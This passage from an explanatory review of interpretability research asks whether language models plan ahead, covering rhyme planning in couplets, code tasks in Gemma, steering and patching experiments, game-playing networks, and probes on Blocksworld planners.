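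The 14-billion-parameter model meets both conditions in these tasks, but only for the word right after the one it is about to write. People also plan one word ahead when they choose between "a" and "an", and that doesn't show they can plan something with many steps, such as a dinner for eight.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen also tested the Qwen-3 models on the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually showed little sign of a plan when it started the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track the shape of a poem became active, and the model used the end of the first line to get the sound it had to match.

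To test for forward planning, the researchers replaced the features for the first line's sound with features for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so their representations at the end of the first line affected how they ended the second.

The test found little evidence of backward planning. If a model had been writing towards the new rhyme, the rest of its second line should have made that rhyme more likely. The test removed the last word of each line and had the model write it again, while still pushing the model towards the new rhyme. The model was about as likely to produce that rhyme after its original line as after the line it had written while being pushed. The earlier words in the line had changed, but they didn't make the new rhyme much more likely.

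There were exceptions over short distances. Sometimes a feature for "night" became active early enough for the model to write "in the night". When the researchers added features like this to simple children's stories, larger models more often produced a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that backward planning is hard to learn, so a model acquires it only after it has exhausted simpler ways to predict text. Teacher forcing may also reduce the need for it, as Bachmann and Nagarajan found in the path-star task. Even if the model fails to predict "an" in training, it sees the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its lack of foresight adds little to its training loss. A model that learns from its own answers through reinforcement learning has to continue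 from its own bad choices, which Hanna and Ameisen think might create more pressure to plan.

### Planning and improvisation in one model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Gemma seems to have improvised the rhyme, though it is as good as Claude's. The researchers checked each word before "habit" and found no features that both represented "habit" and influenced the words leading up to it. Features for the rhyming sound and for compulsion (from "had to grab") combined to produce "habit" only when the model was about to write it.

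Gemma sometimes planned when it wrote short programs. In one task, it had to sort a list of school subjects by mark, which was the second item in each entry. Python counts from zero, so the program had to refer to item 1. Features for "1" were already active just before Gemma wrote the comma that introduces this part of the instruction. When the researchers suppressed these features, Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

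Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that Gemma could solve. They classified its approach as planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, but couldn't classify the other 36. In many of the unclear cases, the later word already appeared in the prompt, or suppressing it turned the output into nonsense. With so many tasks unclassified, we can't say how often Gemma plans, but it evidently doesn't use the same method for every task.

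They then compared this version of Gemma, which had been further trained to follow instructions, with the original. The original solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. For example, it failed to write the formula for the number of balls in a triangular pyramid, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. It had features for the "2" in this formula, but also for a minus sign from an incorrect one. When they suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. Instruction training seems to have helped Gemma choose between plans rather than given it the ability to form them.

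The formula also shows that a model can meet a definition of latent planning while it is echoing. Gemma may well have memorised the formula. If so, the features for "2" could be part of recalling it, and suppressing them would still change what Gemma wrote before the "2". Claude's line about the green meadow is better evidence of planning because Claude had to compose a line leading to a word that the researchers had chosen.

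### How common is it?

Studies from 2026 disagree about how many models plan their rhymes. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They used a simple kind of steering. To move a model from rhymes in "-ing" to rhymes in "-ight", they calculated

v = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ight" lines − average activations for "-ing" lines)

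and added v to the activations of one token at the end of the first line. Gemma 2 9B had followed a line about "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With v added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering changed the rhyme in every model, but in most it worked well only at the last word of the first line. That is weak evidence of planning, because activations at "wing" represent the word the model has just read, including its sound. If researchers make "wing" look like a word ending in "-ight", the model may carry on as usual, look back when it needs a rhyme and find the wrong sound. Changing the word in the prompt would have much the same effect. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere. Steering there had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma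 3 27B.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from another test. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had models finish the remaining line without being told that it came from a poem. All 23 models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have been leading up to that sound.

This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen, who tested models from the same Qwen-3 family. But they left the first line in place, so the model could always look back at it for the sound and needed less help from the second line. Maar and colleagues' test can also pick up much weaker preparation, and it doesn't show how early that preparation starts. A line that ends "sun and" leads up to "rain" even if the model only started preparing for "rain" two words earlier.

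Ma and Rui compared reading information with changing it. In one of their examples, a woman feels "a sudden sense of fright", and in a matching line she feels a sudden sense of fear. They patched activations from the "fear" line into the "fright" line and counted how often the model switched to a rhyme for "fear", such as "appear". These are the rates over five such pairs when they patched every layer at once:

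| Model | Patched at the rhyming word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three of the largest models. Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B used that information at the line break. The others kept going back to the rhyming word itself. A probe could therefore find the information even when the model's output hardly depended on it.

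In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Patching just these five produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for patching everything at the best single layer. The test used only five pairs of lines, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. It shows only that Gemma carries the rhyme forward to the line break. Gemma may store a sound to match, whereas Claude stored particular words.

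Nobody knows why Gemma-3-27B differs from the others. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Llama model is more than twice as big. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning grows with scale, which may be true within a family of models but not enough to predict which families will plan.

A supposed replication of the Claude result also turned out to be weaker than it first looked. Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026) reported that two small models decide on a rhyme at a single token, as Claude does. In one poem, adding a feature for "around" at that token raised the word's probability from almost nothing to 46%. But the token was the last one before the rhyme, when the model was about to write a rhyming word anyway. A correction in July added that making the same change at the line break had no effect in these models.

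### Chess and Sokoban

Networks that play games look further ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. According to Nainani and colleagues, the study found representations of the best moves up to three ply (single-player turns) ahead. The network uses this information to choose a move, taking account of its opponent's likely reply and its own next move. The Sokoban networks went further, representing and using whole routes for the boxes. In both games, the later moves are actions with consequences, so looking ahead to them is much closer to planning than choosing a rhyme is.

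But Leela's network learned from games the program played against itself, and the Sokoban networks learned from reward, so none of them learned from human prose. A careless move can lose the game or block a level for good, so these networks constantly benefit from looking ahead. In most human writing, a model can predict the next word well without knowing how the paragraph ends. A game network also learns only one set of rules, which it can build into its connections, while a language model has to take the rules of a new problem from its prompt. Look-ahead in these networks therefore doesn't show that learning to predict text produces look-ahead too.

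### From rhymes to actions

Claude does some of what planning requires when it writes a couplet. It represents a goal, and that representation changes the steps that lead there. But writing a couplet involves hardly any prediction of what each step will do.

Words in a poem hardly constrain one another. Claude can still end the line with "rabbit" whatever it writes in the middle, though the result may be clumsy. In the Sussman anomaly, by contrast, stacking B on C too early traps A underneath. Claude also didn't have to compare the results of choosing "rabbit" and "habit", since either would do.

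The tasks also differ in how far away the goal is. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, while Corrêa and colleagues' models wrote valid plans with hundreds of actions. A model is unlikely to hold hundreds of future actions in its activations before it starts to write. It may not need to, since it can write out its working or follow a simple routine. So neither a lack of latent planning nor its presence in a couplet would show whether a model can plan.

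### Inside models that stack blocks

The most direct evidence would come from looking inside a language model while it solves a planning problem. *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) did this with two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, after fine-tuning them on Blocksworld problems of up to six steps. The models wrote a completely correct plan for just over 60% of the hardest problems. The researchers then trained probes on 400 correct step-by-step solutions to predict which blocks the model would move later.

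The probes could read a few upcoming moves from the middle and upper layers, but did worse on moves further ahead. The models drew mainly on the description of the goal and the most recent steps. Men and colleagues conclude that the models look ahead over short distances.

The evidence from Men and colleagues has the weakness that Hanna and Ameisen describe. The goal in the prompt already names most of the blocks that have to move. If it says "gray on black", a probe that finds "gray" may be detecting the model's memory of the goal rather than a decision to pick up the gray block two steps from now. Men and colleagues intervened on the models by blocking information from earlier steps, but they didn't change the representation of a later move to see whether the moves before it changed.

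An experiment like the one on Claude would test whether a later action shapes the earlier ones. Suppose block B is on the table, X is on top of C, and Y is on top of D. The goal is to have B on C, so the model should start by moving X. Before it writes anything, researchers could suppress its representation of "stack B on C" and add one for "stack B on D". If it then started by moving Y, the later action would be shaping the earlier ones, in line with the rule that a block must be clear before another is stacked on it. The researchers would also have to check that they hadn't just changed how the model read the goal, perhaps by asking it to repeat the goal afterwards.

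Other studies look for the knowledge that a planner needs. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tests whether models fine-tuned on plans can tell legal actions from illegal ones, and whether their activations encode which facts are true. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a model could have such knowledge and still be unable to work out which actions to choose.

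Kharlapenko and colleagues studied how QwQ-32B represents renamed actions. These representations capture what an action means, not which actions are coming. But they may help the model prepare to plan, because they typically stopped changing much when QwQ moved from examining single actions to trying out sequences of them.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also gave the traces QwQ had written to its base model, the version from before reasoning training. The base model's representations of the renamed actions changed in much the same way, only a little more slowly. So the ability to give an old word a new role apparently came from ordinary training on text. The later training seems to have taught QwQ to write at enough length to use that ability.
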